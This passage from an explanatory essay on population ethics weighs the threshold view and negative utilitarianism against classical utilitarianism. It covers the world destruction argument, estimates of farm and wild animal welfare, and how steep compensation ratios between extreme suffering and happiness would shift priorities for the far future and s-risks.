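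The last reply is that other theories have similar implications. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, imagines a paradise without any suffering. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater, even a trillion and one units instead of a trillion. Knutsson thinks killing to prevent something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. Killing people to make room for happier ones seems much harder to justify.

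A critic could answer that negative utilitarianism implies the destruction of the world in more cases than classical utilitarianism does, including a paradise where someone will one day have a mild pain. Knutsson replies that nobody has explained how to count possible cases. He is right, but a world with a little suffering is less far-fetched than one whose inhabitants someone can replace at will. His defence also works better for people who give happiness no weight than for people who hold the threshold view. In a paradise without extreme suffering, the threshold view ranks outcomes as classical utilitarianism does, so on a utilitarian account of right action it has the same implication about replacing the inhabitants. If extreme suffering lies ahead, it also shares negative utilitarianism's implication about destroying the world.

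Concern for equality can lead in the same direction. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another 20, and we add 998 more people at 20. The number of unequal pairs rises from one to 999. If every unequal pair makes the world worse and equal pairs do not make it better, then, considering equality alone, it would be best if nobody else were born. Mogensen finds both assumptions credible for people who think inequality is bad in itself. Most of them would answer that equality is one value among several and that the happiness of future people can outweigh it, but a defender of the threshold view cannot say that this happiness outweighs torture.

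### Animals and the balance of the world

The second premise matters even to people who have no interest in the threshold view, because barely bad lives may be the most common kind of life. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any time. There are about 1.25 million ants for every human. If ants feel anything, and the average ant's life is bad by one 1.25-millionth of the amount by which the average human life is good, the ants alone would cancel out all human welfare in a simple sum.

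Many wild animals may well have bad lives. A lioness may have 20 cubs in her lifetime, a mouse 1,000 young and a cod a million, and in the most fertile species almost none of the offspring survive to breed. Most live briefly and die painfully. But they may be barely conscious when they die, and Mogensen suggests that their lives therefore fall only just short of being worth living.

Mogensen makes a similar suggestion about broilers, chickens raised for meat. US producers slaughtered nearly 9 billion of them in 2007, at four to eight weeks old. Each had about 0.7 square feet of space just before slaughter. In one study, about 28% had some pain from leg problems and 3.3% could hardly walk. Mogensen relies on the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who judge that broilers' lives are on average worth living. He thinks that if they are wrong, they are probably not far wrong.

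Experts disagree more than this suggests. Knutsson reports the lifetime scores that Norwood and Sara Shields, an animal welfare specialist, gave on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animals on US farms | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |
| Dairy cows | 4 | 0 |
| Broiler chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
| Egg-laying hens in cages | −8 | −7 |

The two almost agree about caged hens but are 11 points apart on broilers, which are by far the most numerous animals in the table. If Shields is right, billions of broilers have lives that are very bad by the standards of a chicken. Whether they are also far worse than "barely bad" compared with human lives depends on how much a chicken can suffer, which we can't tell from the scores.

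If the second premise is true, the number of such lives could make the world bad on balance, however well the luckiest humans live. If it is false, an optimist can say that the best human lives outweigh all the ants and young cod together. But this reply applies only to barely bad lives, and would not show that the best human lives make up for the animals or people who suffer severely. On the threshold view, even one tortured life makes the whole population worse than nobody existing, however many ants there are.

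### What changes in practice

In present-day decisions, a steep compensation ratio can give the same results as lexical priority. According to the earlier estimate, cluster headache patients together spend about 5 million days, or 120 million hours, a year in pain rated 9 or above. If all 8 billion people on Earth were happy every day, they would have about 2.9 trillion happy days a year, or roughly 24,000 for each of those hours. Anyone who thinks it takes more than 24,000 happy days (about 67 years) to offset an hour of this pain must conclude that cluster headaches alone outweigh everyone's happiness, whether their ratio is a million, a trillion or infinite.

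The choice of ratio makes the greatest difference to priorities for the far future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most, because so many people may live then. Bergman accepts this focus but thinks the main aim should be to prevent extreme suffering, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's argument is often taken to support making the future population as large and happy as possible.

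Suppose that if humanity survives, 10^28 people will live, and one in a billion of them, or 10^19, will have a tortured life. Suppose also that a tortured life scores −10,000 and every other life 50, as in the first example of total utilitarianism. Preventing all the torture would then be worth 10^23. Raising the chance of survival by one in a million would be worth about 5 × 10^23, or five times as much. A total utilitarian with these scores should therefore work on survival first, if the two projects cost the same.

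On the threshold view, by contrast, the added chance of survival is bad because it adds an expected ten trillion tortured lives. A finite ratio gives the same result if it is steep enough. In this example, a tortured life must be more than a billion times as bad as a happy life is good. Bergman's doubts about whether any suffering is strictly beyond compensation therefore need not change his priorities, as long as he thinks the ratio is that steep.

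He suggests spending more on preventing extreme suffering, being more careful about creating beings that can suffer, and taking seriously s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He is especially wary of steps that could lead to vast populations in which some people suffer extremely, even if most are happy, or that could make such suffering permanent. He does not conclude that people should stop having children, because the descendants of those who kept having them would replace those who stopped, and humanity would continue without the values of those who stopped. He also wants to cooperate with people who have other moral views. Knutsson thinks that both negative and classical utilitarians have strong practical reasons to compromise.

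A finite ratio and lexical priority would lead to different conclusions if extreme suffering became very rare. Suppose better treatment reduced the 120 million hours of severe cluster headache a year to 1,200. At a million happy days for each hour, offsetting them would take 1.2 billion happy days a year, about 0.04% of the total in a world where everyone is happy. If no other extreme suffering remained, someone who accepts that ratio could consider the world's survival well worth securing, but someone who gives each of those hours lexical priority over happiness could not do so until they were eliminated too.
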